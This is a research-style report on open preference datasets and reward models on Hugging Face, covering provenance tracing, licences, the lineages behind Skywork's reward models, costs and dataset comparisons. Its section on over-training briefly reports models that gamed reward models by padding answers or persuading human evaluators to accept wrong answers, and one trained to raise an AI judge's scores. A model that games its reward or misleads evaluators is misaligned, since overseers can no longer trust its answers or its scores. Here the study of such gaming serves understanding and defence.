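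In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker used data from July 2024 to trace 53,151 chains of models, following declared links from an original model to the end of each chain. The chains averaged 6.2 models. In more than four-fifths of them, the owner of the last model owned none of the earlier ones. The longest chain has 40 models, but one user made 39 of them, apparently by repeating one small change.

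Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, ahead of the Chinese company DeepSeek at 9.6%. This publisher mostly re-releases other developers' models in compressed form. To account for such re-releases, Longpre and colleagues can attribute a download to the original model and its developer.

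This accounting mostly leaves out reward models and preference datasets. Skywork's 8B reward model appears in a family tree as a child of Llama 3.1, and LxzGordon's model can appear beneath it. But if a startup trains a Qwen chat model with reinforcement learning against the Skywork model, the tree places the new chat model under Qwen, with no link to Skywork. The chat model's downloads are therefore not credited to the reward model used to train it.

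Research on detecting a model's origins has the same gap. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the declared base-model tag as its most reliable ground truth, even for models that went through RLHF. Its benchmark therefore tests whether a method can find the base model but doesn't test whether it can identify the reward model.

Model cards have a separate field for datasets, but the entries are hard to use. The most common entry in Laufer and colleagues' data was "imagefolder", a generic name that Hugging Face's software gives to any folder of pictures. Stalnaker found 34,159 references to datasets that did not match any public dataset on the site. Some of these datasets may have been private or deleted, and other references were probably typing errors. Another 1,416 entries named a model instead of a dataset, and Stalnaker could not tell whether these were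 mistakes or whether the publisher had trained on that model's output.

Even publishers who try to be accurate can record a base model ambiguously or wrongly. In 16,477 cases, a publisher gave a base model's name without its owner. One common entry was "roberta-base", a name that 39 other models on the site shared with the well-known original. Publishers also listed 675 models as their own parent. A mistake like this usually stops ordinary software from installing, so somebody fixes it, but a model runs perfectly well with a wrong entry on its card.

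### Training data and licences on model cards

The often repeated figure that only 14% of models name their training data comes from Pepe and colleagues, who found a dataset tag on 22,572 of 159,132 models in February 2023. The figure is more than three years old and includes only machine-readable tags.

They also read 389 cards by hand, mostly for the most downloaded models in each field, and found that 226 (58%) named or described some training data. Only 143 of those 226 models used the tag, so a program that reads only tags would have missed more than a third of them. For 72 models, the card mentioned the data without linking to it, and in some cases nobody outside the developer could obtain it.

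Popular models have since become less open about their data. Longpre and colleagues estimate that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Both figures are much higher than 14% because models are weighted by downloads, and popular models tend to have better documentation. Popular datasets also tend to be better documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) found that 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Leading preference datasets are therefore likely to have more complete cards than the average dataset, though a complete card can still contain errors.

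Many models have no documentation. Only 67% of those in Laufer and colleagues' data had a model card. Erfan and colleagues tried to generate an "AI bill of materials" (a standard, machine-readable list of what went into a model) for more widely used models. Their software always produced the basic structure, but the parts that would help someone judge a model, such as its limitations, its safety risks and a meaningful description, were often weak or missing.

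Licences have been missing from about two-thirds of models for years.

| Source | Date of the data | Models with a declared licence |
|---|---|---|
| Pepe and colleagues | February 2023 | 32% |
| Stalnaker | July 2024 | 37.8% |
| RedMonk | May 2026 | slightly over 30% |

The last figure comes from *hugging face licensing* (2026) by RedMonk, an analyst firm that follows software developers. The three sources covered different sets of models, so the small rise and fall may not be real. Datasets declared a licence less often than models, with only 27.6% of the 175,000 in Stalnaker's data doing so. A company has no clear permission to train on a preference dataset that declares no licence.

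Licence information also changes between parent and child models. Stalnaker compared 274,104 such pairs and found differences in 24% of them. In nearly a third of the pairs that differed, the parent had a licence and the child listed none. Later models in the line restored a dropped licence only 15.9% of the time. Some of the differences are legitimate, because a parent's terms may allow a new licence.

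Even a correct licence tag can give too little information about an alignment component. Stalnaker cites Meta's Llama 3 licence, which allows fine-tuning but forbids using the model's output to train a competing model. Many preference datasets consist of answers from language models, so their users need to know which model generated the answers and under what terms. Hugging Face has no standard field for linking a dataset to the model that generated its answers.

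### Filling in the missing records

In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models. More than half lacked a licence tag or a description of how their publisher had derived them from a parent model, and the researchers tried to recover some of this missing information automatically.

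Their method uses each model's configuration file, which the software needs to build the network before loading its weights. Publishers can leave a card blank, but a model without this file usually won't run in Hugging Face's standard software. The method checks which settings the file contains and combines this information with any existing tags. Publishers of derived models tend to drop general settings for writing text and add settings for a specific task or for compression. A classifier trained on well-documented models can use these patterns to predict missing entries for other models. It correctly predicted the broad type of model in 97.7% of cases and the task in 91.3%.

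Filling the gaps more than quadrupled the number of lines of descent in which every step has a label, from 31,795 to 131,788. Ajibode and colleagues describe this as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the newly traceable lines' share of the final total. The share of licence patterns that appeared incompatible rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%, so the well-documented models had already given a fair idea of how common such conflicts are.

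This method is useful for tracing how a model descends from its base, but less useful for tracing alignment components. It labels links between parent and child models that publishers have already declared. It does not search for undeclared datasets or reward models, and the configuration file would rarely reveal them. If a developer trains two copies of a Llama model, one with DPO on UltraFeedback and the other with reinforcement learning against ArmoRM, their configuration files can contain identical settings.

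### From UltraFeedback to chat models and reward models

The UltraFeedback dataset has spread in several versions because each group that wanted preference pairs had to make them from the dataset's ratings. Hugging Face's alignment team took the answer with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. It used the pairs to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023, with DPO.

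After finding faults in the overall scores, Argilla made its own pairs from averaged ratings and used them to train another chat model, Notus. Notus and Zephyr started from the same partly trained model and share a set of ratings, but in some cases they learned to prefer different answers.

Developers also used UltraFeedback's ratings to train reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez list UltraFeedback as one of three training sources for Eurus-RM-7B, and their larger pool includes a reward model that Ai2 trained on it for the Tülu 2.5 project. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Skywork-Reward* that Dong and colleagues included UltraFeedback in a collection of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. Liu and colleagues trained two reward models on that collection for comparison.

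The card for Ray2333's GRM-llama3.2-3B-sftreg lists a preference dataset from the account hendrydong, which apparently belongs to Hanze Dong, first author of *RLHF Workflow*. The dataset is probably the same collection of 700,000 pairs. If so, UltraFeedback's ratings also went into Ray2333's model. The card names only the mixture, so a reader has to look up its contents to find UltraFeedback.

The original dataset's influence weakens with each such step. Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback alone, but in the larger collection it is one of eight sources. Some users keep even less of it. Sun and colleagues, for example, replaced its preference labels with PairRM's. Counting everything "built on UltraFeedback" would give all these cases equal weight.

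### From ArmoRM to Skywork's reward models

The line that begins with ArmoRM is better documented, because Liu and colleagues published a detailed account of the data behind Skywork's first reward models. ArmoRM predicts 19 qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small network sets the weight of each based on the prompt. Several of the 19 are UltraFeedback ratings, so this line also draws on UltraFeedback.

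The Magpie project used ArmoRM to label preference data without human judges. It gave a Llama chat model only the opening marker of a conversation, and the model continued it with a plausible user question. The Llama model then wrote five answers to each question. The answer ArmoRM scored highest became the chosen answer, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected answer.

Skywork began with about 378,000 pairs from seven public datasets, and about 93% of them came from Magpie's four datasets. To prevent Magpie from dominating the mix, Liu and colleagues kept only its best pairs, again according to ArmoRM. They ranked the pairs by the average score of the chosen and rejected answers, then took the top 30% of pairs about mathematics, the top 30% about programming and the top 10% of everything else.

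While doing this, Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters higher than answers from models with 70 billion. They suspected a bias in ArmoRM, so they subtracted 0.1 from the 8-billion model's scores and 0.05 from those of the older 70-billion model. This changed which pairs they selected, but not which answer in a pair counted as better, because both answers lost the same amount.

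The finished collection has 81,973 pairs, usually called Skywork's 80K dataset.

| Who judged the pairs | Datasets | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Four Magpie datasets | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | HelpSteer2, WildGuardMix | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% |

Nearly three-quarters of the preferences in a dataset from the company Skywork came from an academic group's reward model with 8 billion parameters. Skywork trained two reward models on the dataset, one based on Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. It later removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench and retrained both models. The retrained Llama version has 77,305 downloads.

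Others then built on Skywork's data. INF Tech had GPT-4o estimate how much better the chosen answer was in each corrected pair, information that Dorka found missing from ordinary pairs. It then trained INF-ORM on the result. Liu and colleagues also name four papers that used their data, including those by Lou and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues.

Of the five reward models in the download table, Skywork's 8B model and INF-ORM both descend from a third, ArmoRM. They score 92.8 and 95.0 on RewardBench, compared with 90.5 for ArmoRM, so they are more than copies of it. But a developer who checks the Skywork model's choices against INF-ORM's gets less independent confirmation than the different names suggest. Ghazaryan and Dönmez give the same warning about biases that these models share.

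Base-model tags would reveal almost none of this. They list ArmoRM under Llama 3 and the other two under Llama 3.1, with nothing to connect them. A reader could follow dataset tags from INF-ORM to Skywork's collection and then to Magpie. But ArmoRM's role in this line was to supply labels, which neither field is meant to record.

How far this lineage extends into recent chat models is uncertain. Apertus and Rufus-Air are better documented than most, because their documentation names the Skywork reward model each used. But those reward models belong to the later V2 family, and their names alone don't show whether their training data included any of ArmoRM's 59,539 judgements.

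## What do small teams make possible that would otherwise be missing?

Downloading preference judgements instead of buying them may save a project several hundred thousand dollars or only a few hundred, depending mostly on whether people or an AI model made the judgements.

### What reuse saves

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with prices updated for 2026, puts one human preference judgement at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A judgement from a strong AI model costs less than one cent. A dataset of 60,000 pairs would therefore cost $60,000 to $600,000 with human judges, but under $600 with an AI judge.

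UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, so downloading the dataset saves an amount closer to the cost of AI ratings than of human ones. *VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) describes it as 63,967 prompts with four answers each. Even with a separate AI call for each of those 255,868 answers, the ratings would cost at most about $2,600 today, plus the cost of generating the answers. The saving used to be larger. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 for a GPT-4 judgement and $0.67 for a human one, or $3,600 and $40,200 for 60,000 pairs.

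Open human judgements save far more, but they are scarce. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. According to the textbook, even a smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, and the buyer often has to discard much of the early work. By default, such contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data.

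Training a reward model is cheap by comparison. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that one pass through the data used 64 hours of computing on H100 data-centre graphics cards for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,280 hours for a 70-billion-parameter one. *PocketRL* (2026) found that the average rental price of an H100 across several providers was $3.28 an hour in late November 2026.

| What a team would otherwise pay for | Approximate cost |
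|---|---|
| 60,000 human judgements | $60,000 to $600,000 |
| 60,000 AI judgements | under $600 |
| One training pass, 8-billion-parameter reward model | $210 |
| One training pass, 70-billion-parameter reward model | $4,200 |

The price depends on the provider and the dataset. *AquiLLM* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies charge $7 to $11 an hour, and at those rates the smaller model would cost $450 to $700. At the low end, a full training run in *ResponseRank* (2025) took about an hour and a half on one H100, which costs roughly $5.

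Finding good settings costs more than the final run. *RewardBench 2* lists results for 15 combinations of base model, dataset, learning rate and number of training passes. Training all 15 from scratch would take 30 passes in total, or about $6,300 at the same prices. A team that downloads a finished reward model also avoids these trials.

Using a reward can take more compute than making one. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project for Cantonese, used 327 GPU-hours for further pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation combined. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then took 1,697 hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts. *PocketRL*, by contrast, estimates that 500 training steps on mathematics for a 7-billion-parameter model would cost only $7 on a single consumer graphics card. A hobbyist who can now afford the training still needs someone's judgements for questions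 without checkable answers.

A free reward model may also be a poor fit for its new user's model. *RewardBench 2* compares a reward model built on a Llama chat model, which scored 72.9 on the benchmark, with one built on Ai2's Tulu model, which scored 55.6. Training a Tulu model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, led to an average of 60.7 on later tests with the Tulu-based reward model and 54.5 with the Llama-based one. For picking the best of 16 answers, the Llama-based one did better, with 56.4 against 51.5. Borrowing a reward model seems safer for picking answers than for reinforcement learning, where a reward model from the same family as the model in training has an advantage.

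### What OpenAssistant's volunteers contributed

OpenAssistant got its human judgements from 13,500 volunteers, who completed over 625,000 tasks. Even at $1 per task, a low rate given that many tasks involved writing a full answer, that work would have cost over $625,000.

Kilcher and colleagues designed the collection process so that the project lost little when somebody quit. The website broke each conversation into small jobs and passed each one to whoever was available. Several volunteers reviewed each new prompt, because the rest of the conversation depended on it. If they judged it to be spam or unsuitable, the conversation stopped. Writing prompts was so popular that the organisers used a lottery to choose which ones others would answer.

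Volunteers earned part of their points for an answer only after others had ranked it highly and agreed that it wasn't spam, and they could lose points for bad contributions. The software automatically removed messages that enough users had marked as spam, and moderators handled other reports.

To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on 74,781 messages. The average obscenity score was 1.97% among deleted messages and 0.57% among those that were kept. The difference suggests that the moderators removed the right kind of material, but both averages are low. Detoxify alone would have missed many of the deleted messages, some of which were probably removed for factual errors or poor grammar.

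The volunteers were less varied than the dataset's 35 languages suggest. English and Spanish dominate the dataset, and Spanish does so partly because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. Of 270 survey respondents, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so active members probably answered more often, but they also wrote more of the data.

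The data was also not ideal for training reward models, because volunteers ranked replies that people had written, whereas a reward model in reinforcement learning has to score a language model's replies. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their mixed results. Reinforcement learning raised a 30-billion-parameter Llama model's chat rating from 979 to 1,068 but lowered its programming score from 0.20 to 0.15.

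Chatbot Arena, a public website, avoids this mismatch by having visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. *Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that one release contains 33,000 comparisons from 13,000 IP addresses, and lists that release and OpenAssistant's data as the main multilingual preference datasets.

### Coverage of smaller languages

Most work on preference training has dealt with English and Chinese, as *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* points out. Smaller languages often lack both datasets written by native speakers and models fluent enough to generate substitutes. The paper tests a workaround in Norwegian Bokmål, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward model with poor Norwegian scores them. Native speakers rated the results for fluency, and training on the model's own answers proved crucial. A small language may therefore need a fluent starting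 model more than it needs its own reward model.

Other researchers have built components for neglected languages. Sha and Zhu (2026), in *Verifying the Subjective*, released reward models and a benchmark for languages with little available text. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes compact safety classifiers for Polish. *CREST* (2025) aims to cover 100 languages with a single classifier. Its developers grouped the languages by similarity, chose one or two well-resourced ones from each group, and machine-translated safety training data into these 13 languages. The classifier is not trained on safety examples in the other 87, and translation may miss insults and code words that exist only in one language.

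Large companies now claim similar coverage. *Bielik Guard* notes that Alibaba's Qwen3Guard classifiers support 119 languages. But support can mean very different levels of accuracy, as a small test in *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) illustrates. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter classifier on little data and compared it with models from larger publishers on 100 harmful prompts in several languages. Because every prompt is harmful, the paper's scores convert directly into the number of prompts each classifier caught.

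| Classifier | Parameters (billions) | English | Bengali | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 98 | 61 | 88 |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 98 | 91 | 93 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 2 | 52 | 35 | 44 |
| Google's ShieldGemma | 9 | 83 | 74 | 79 |
| GuardReasoner | 3 | 97 | 85 | 95 |
| The paper's classifier | 3 | 96 | 82 | 81 |

Meta's small classifier catches almost every harmful prompt in English but misses 39 of the 100 in Bengali. The new classifier does much better in Bengali but worse in Hindi, and Meta's larger 8-billion-parameter model beats it in both. The new classifier therefore has an advantage only in some languages, and only for users who can't run the larger model. The test has no harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

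### Reward models that outsiders can examine

In 2023, outsiders could study very few reward models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) found few open examples or descriptions of how developers trained and tested them. Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* called the reward model the only part of RLHF that researchers had never had substantive access to. Nathan Lambert contributed to both, so they reflect one well-informed observer's view.

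Researchers now have many to choose from, and some of their methods need the model's files. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, studied a preference for confident answers, among other biases. They compared a reward model's internal activations on answers with and without the words "I'm not entirely sure", and took the average difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. If h is the list of activations that the last layer turns into a score, the corrected version is

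h_new = h − (p · h) p.

Removing the part of h that points along p reduced the bias in all five reward models. Before this correction, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Nobody could make the correction through an interface that returns only a score.

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only the last layer of each of five reward models. This raised the accuracy of one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, from 20.3% to 56.1% on a test where style conflicts with people's preferences. Chat models they trained with the edited version were less wordy and flattered users less, while their quality stayed about the same.

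Small teams supplied about half of the reward models in four recent studies of bias.

| Study | Reward models examined closely | From small teams |
|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | 10 | 7, from three personal accounts and RLHFlow |
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | 5 | 2, from RLHFlow and OpenBMB |
| Fein and colleagues | 5 | 1, from OpenAssistant |
| Liu, Miao and colleagues | 5 | 3, two from Ray2333 and one from a group including Wei Xiong of the University of Illinois |

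That makes 13 of 25 entries, counting repeats. Four studies are a small sample, and researchers could have done much of this work on company models alone. But Fein and colleagues benefited from studying a variety of models. OpenAssistant's old reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones from Skywork and Ai2 penalised length so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A study of the newer models alone would have shown only the overcorrection.

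### Who decides what counts as a good answer

Having many publishers of preference datasets and reward models could in principle bring many views of what makes a good answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that AI-judged data shifts decisions about what counts as good from the people who contribute data to the judge model and whoever writes its instructions. It gives the example of Anthropic's 2022 constitution, a set of written principles for an AI judge, which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Google's AI principles, among other Western sources. A student who has GPT-4 label a preference dataset leaves most of these decisions to OpenAI, even though the student publishes the dataset.

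Shared base models narrow the variety further, so reward models from different publishers don't have fully independent preferences. All ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' study were built on Google's or Meta's models. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models slightly favor answers from their own base model, even when the researchers separated the models by training data.

The case that small teams broaden the values in language models so far rests mostly on what they could do rather than what they have done. OpenAssistant let thousands of people decide which values a model should reflect, though young men were probably overrepresented. The Swiss project behind Apertus went further on controversial questions by having its judge model follow a written charter, but Apertus is a large project.

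### Should laboratories release their reward models?

*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, a post on the LessWrong forum from soon after ChatGPT's launch, argues that laboratories should "at least" release their reward models, whether or not they release their language models. According to the post, a free reward model would reduce the alignment tax, which is the lost performance, extra development work and delay that can come with aligning a model. It would also let outsiders look for failures while the stakes were still low, and let the public see and influence the values reflected in the scores. The post argues that the danger of release is small because a language model gets most of its abilities from pre-training.

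The post also argues that companies would benefit. An open project could attract mathematicians to judge advanced proofs and poets to carefully check the syllables in a haiku, which ordinary labellers can't do. The post predicts that open reward models and datasets would "dramatically outcompete" anything a company could build alone.

Two commenters objected. One feared that less skilled users would over-train against a public reward model, get bad chatbots and cause a backlash. That commenter suggested releasing the trained language models instead. The other compared a public scoring rule to search-engine optimisation, in which people write pages to rank higher.

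The cost argument has held up fairly well. Even Amazon, which could easily afford to train its own reward model, used a downloaded one for Rufus-Air. But such models came mainly from Skywork, Nvidia, Ai2 and academic groups, and the 2026 textbook still describes commercial RLHF as closed. Much of the benefit therefore came without the release the post called for.

The prediction about expert data has held up less well. Poets and mathematicians have not built anything on the scale of Nvidia's HelpSteer series, which the textbook describes as the largest recent source of open human preference data. The textbook also says that many companies see their private human data as a major advantage.

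Over-training has been a real problem, and not only for unskilled users. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reviews cases where models padded their answers to raise the score, or became so persuasive that human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Amazon's engineers guarded against over-training by running the reward-model stage last and penalising overlong answers. Access to the reward model also helps with repairs, as Liu, Miao and colleagues' edits show. Openness seems to have done more good than harm here.

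Secrecy gives limited protection against gaming. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to raise an AI judge's scores using about $500 of queries through a paid interface. A reply under the LessWrong post proposed an open reward for training and a hidden one for testing. Developers can get part of that protection by testing with a different judge, as Liu, Miao and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 5. A chatbot that has learned to game one reward model can still fail the test, unless both judges share a bias.

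### If only large organisations published

Without small teams, most developers would still find usable models and datasets. They would have Skywork's newer reward models, Meta's and Alibaba's safety classifiers, and Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has over 40,000 human-annotated samples under a permissive licence. At $1 to $10 each, those judgements would cost $40,000 to $400,000, which few small teams could pay.

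Some small-team releases would be easy to replace. ArmoRM labelled 73% of Skywork's first preference collection, but Skywork could probably have used another judge. Losing other releases would matter more to particular users, such as Polish developers who want a classifier small enough to run cheaply, or researchers who compare biases across independently trained reward models. One individual's data mixture and several small teams' detectors also do well in side-by-side tests.

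OpenAssistant would probably be the hardest to replace. The textbook says that no open model in 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAssistant published its models, data, code and contributor guidelines in 2023, so the statement presumably refers to current models. Even this project relied on companies for computing. Redmond AI donated it for training, and Stability AI and Hugging Face donated it for running the models.

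## How good are the open preference datasets?

Developers have often had to choose a preference dataset by reputation, because published tests used different models and training settings. In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues compared five popular datasets under the same conditions.

### Five datasets, the same training

Djuhera and colleagues compared the datasets using two main starting models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. Both had already learned to imitate good answers from the same Ai2 dataset. The researchers trained a fresh copy of each model on each preference dataset, using DPO with identical settings and one pass through the data. They then ran the same 14 tests on every copy, covering knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and programming.

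| Dataset | Builder | Pairs | Llama average | Qwen average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | – | – | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | Ai2, a non-profit institute | 272,898 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO (orpo-dpo-mix-40k) | Maxime Labonne, an individual | 44,218 | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | OpenBMB, a group with academic roots | over 60,000 | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer2 | Nvidia, a company | about 10,700 | 50.44 | 57.02 |
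| Code-Preference-Pairs | Vezora, a Hugging Face account | over 55,000 | 50.16 | 58.11 |

A well-funded institute made the best dataset, but Labonne's mixture came second and beat Nvidia's human-labelled dataset by about a point and a half on both models. Labonne built the mixture by selecting other people's pairs, many of them from Argilla, in which the chosen answer had a high enough score.

Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six other models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and TuluDPO came first among the five datasets every time. Second place is less certain because the averages for Labonne's mixture and UltraFeedback are swapped between the paper's summary table and its detailed results for all six models. Depending on which is right, Labonne's mixture beats UltraFeedback on seven of the eight models or on only three. It beats Nvidia's dataset on all eight or on six, so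 that result is more certain.

### Why Nvidia's dataset scored low

Nvidia's dataset, HelpSteer2, is much smaller than the others. Each update used 128 pairs, so one pass gave the model about 2,130 updates with TuluDPO, 345 with Labonne's mixture and 83 with HelpSteer2. The comparison therefore shows what a developer gets from one pass through each dataset, but not which dataset has the better pairs.

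Size is only part of the explanation, since Labonne's mixture has fewer pairs than UltraFeedback and still did better on both main models. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. Adding more pairs from the same dataset often didn't improve the results. On safety questions, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF worked better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

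The choice of tests also favoured Labonne's mixture. About 29% of its prompts are about mathematics, compared with 3% in Nvidia's dataset, and the two mathematics tests account for nearly half of the mixture's lead on the Llama model. Nvidia's dataset scored higher on instruction following, 73.9 against 71.7.

Djuhera and colleagues' own method may have hurt Nvidia's dataset too. The dataset contains ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and they made pairs by comparing mean ratings. Suppose a short, correct answer gets 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and a longer one with a mistake gets 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3. A plain average of all five ratings is 2.8 for the first and 3.2 for the second, so the longer, less accurate answer would become the chosen one.

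Training on Code-Preference-Pairs barely changed the Llama model's average score because gains and losses on individual tests nearly cancelled out. Each pair in the dataset contains a working program with comments and a copy into which the builder inserted bugs. The model's score on one programming test rose from 57.9 to 70.7, the best result of the five, while its score on a test of school science questions fell from 55.0 to 45.1. A developer making a coding assistant might reasonably choose this dataset even though it came last on the Llama model.

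None of the 14 tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or whether people enjoy talking to it. The ranking therefore mainly reflects skills with checkable answers, which are only part of what developers want from preference training.

### Checking the pairs one by one

The reward model FsfairX agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded preferences in four of the five datasets. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful answer.

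People disagree with each other about as often as an outside judge disagrees with these labels, so a disagreement rate of 20–30% doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are mistakes. Shen and colleagues cite earlier projects in which human judges agreed 73% and 76% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues cite 59–68% agreement with humans for UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4. If an outside judge matched 95% of such labels, that would be more suspicious than a match of 75%.

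Many pairs also have no clear winner. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the common version of UltraFeedback picks rejected answers at random. If two of the four answers tie for the top score, there is a one-in-three chance that they form the pair. DPO then trains the model to prefer one of two answers that GPT-4 rated equally good.

The audit also found weak prompts. A general language model rated more than 75% of the prompts in four datasets as good or excellent, but it rated 35% of those in HelpSteer2 as average or worse, often because the user's request was unclear. FsfairX gave similar scores to the two answers in most HelpSteer2 pairs, so these pairs may teach a model relatively little.

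### Was the judge grading its own training data?

FsfairX was trained on some of the data that Djuhera and colleagues used it to judge, although they call it an independent judge. Dong and colleagues, who built FsfairX, list ten training sources with about 849,000 pairs in total. UltraFeedback supplies 340,025 of these, or 40%. Each UltraFeedback prompt has four answers, which allow six comparisons, so the 63,591 prompts that Dong and colleagues used allow about 381,500. They kept 89% of these after removing ties and near-ties. Most of the UltraFeedback pairs that FsfairX judged were therefore pairs it had been trained on.

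Other datasets also overlap. TuluDPO contains part of UltraFeedback. The training list also includes three Argilla datasets of the kind used in Labonne's mixture, and the first HelpSteer, which preceded the version in the comparison.

A reward model should agree more often with labels it was trained on, so this overlap would make the datasets look better than they are. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* provided an outside check by re-scoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained without UltraFeedback. That model agreed with 73.0% of the labels, compared with about 75% for FsfairX. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the two results are not clearly different.

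ArmoRM, another judge in the re-scoring, agreed with 74.6% of UltraFeedback's labels. It isn't independent either, because five of the qualities it learned to predict are UltraFeedback scores, according to *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026). Training on UltraFeedback's labels thus seems to raise later agreement with them very little, probably because a reward model learns general patterns from hundreds of thousands of pairs and doesn't memorise each verdict. The circularity therefore probably didn't change the UltraFeedback result much.

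Djuhera and colleagues' own check is weaker. They scored TuluDPO and Labonne's mixture with a Skywork reward model and compared the spread of score gaps between chosen and rejected answers. The two judges produced similar spreads, although Skywork's had more extreme values in both directions. But similar spreads don't show that the judges flag the same pairs. The spreads could match even if each judge flagged a different quarter of a dataset, which would leave half of it flagged. Counting the pairs on which both judges agreed would have settled this.

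The check also left out UltraFeedback, where the overlap was greatest. The second judge appears to come from Skywork's first series, whose labels came mostly from ArmoRM, so it was not fully independent.

### What filtering gained

A retraining experiment gives better evidence for the audit. Djuhera and colleagues deleted the pairs in which FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher, then trained both models again on the remaining pairs in each dataset, and all ten averages rose.

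| Dataset | Gain on Llama | Gain on Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Labonne's mixture | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.46 | 0.65 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The tests have fixed answers or rules, so a model can't score well on them merely by writing in a style that FsfairX scores highly. The paper reports no margins of error, and a half-point rise could be chance, but ten rises out of ten probably aren't. The deleted pairs were on average less useful than the rest, regardless of how many contained mistakes.

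Selecting pairs by the size of the gap helped less. On HelpSteer3, Nvidia's newer dataset, deleting the pairs that FsfairX ranked the other way raised the average by 0.72 points on Llama and 0.37 on Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with the widest gaps lowered it by 1.08 points on Llama and 0.67 on Qwen.

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found something similar in UltraFeedback. They set aside the third of prompts whose four answers varied most in quality, then split the rest into those with good answers and those with poor ones. They trained a Llama model on each part with DPO and with SimPO, a related method, and measured its win rate on the chat test AlpacaEval.

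| Training data | DPO win rate | SimPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All of UltraFeedback | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Third with the most varied answers | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Third with consistently good answers | 17.7% | 25.2% |

With DPO, training on a third of the data was thus almost as good as training on all of it, and with SimPO it was much better. The advantage depended on which scores were used to select the data. With SimPO, selecting by ArmoRM's scores gave 27.6%, while selecting by UltraFeedback's own GPT-4 ratings gave 16.3%, slightly worse than using all the data. On a smaller dataset with human labels, the choice of pairs made little difference.

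UltraMix is 30% smaller than Ai2's TuluDPO, but all eight models scored higher when trained on it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Training the Llama model took 8 hours of computing with UltraMix and 11 with TuluDPO. But 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so it is mainly a cleaned-up version of that dataset. Labonne's mixture supplies about 5%, and HelpSteer2 less than 2%.

Some of UltraMix's lead may come from tuning to the tests. Djuhera and colleagues chose which pairs to add back after seeing the first version's results, then ran the same 14 tests again. The first version had beaten TuluDPO on only six of the eight models, and by less than a point. The final recipe also worked on the six extra models, but nobody has shown the same gain on tests that weren't used to design it.

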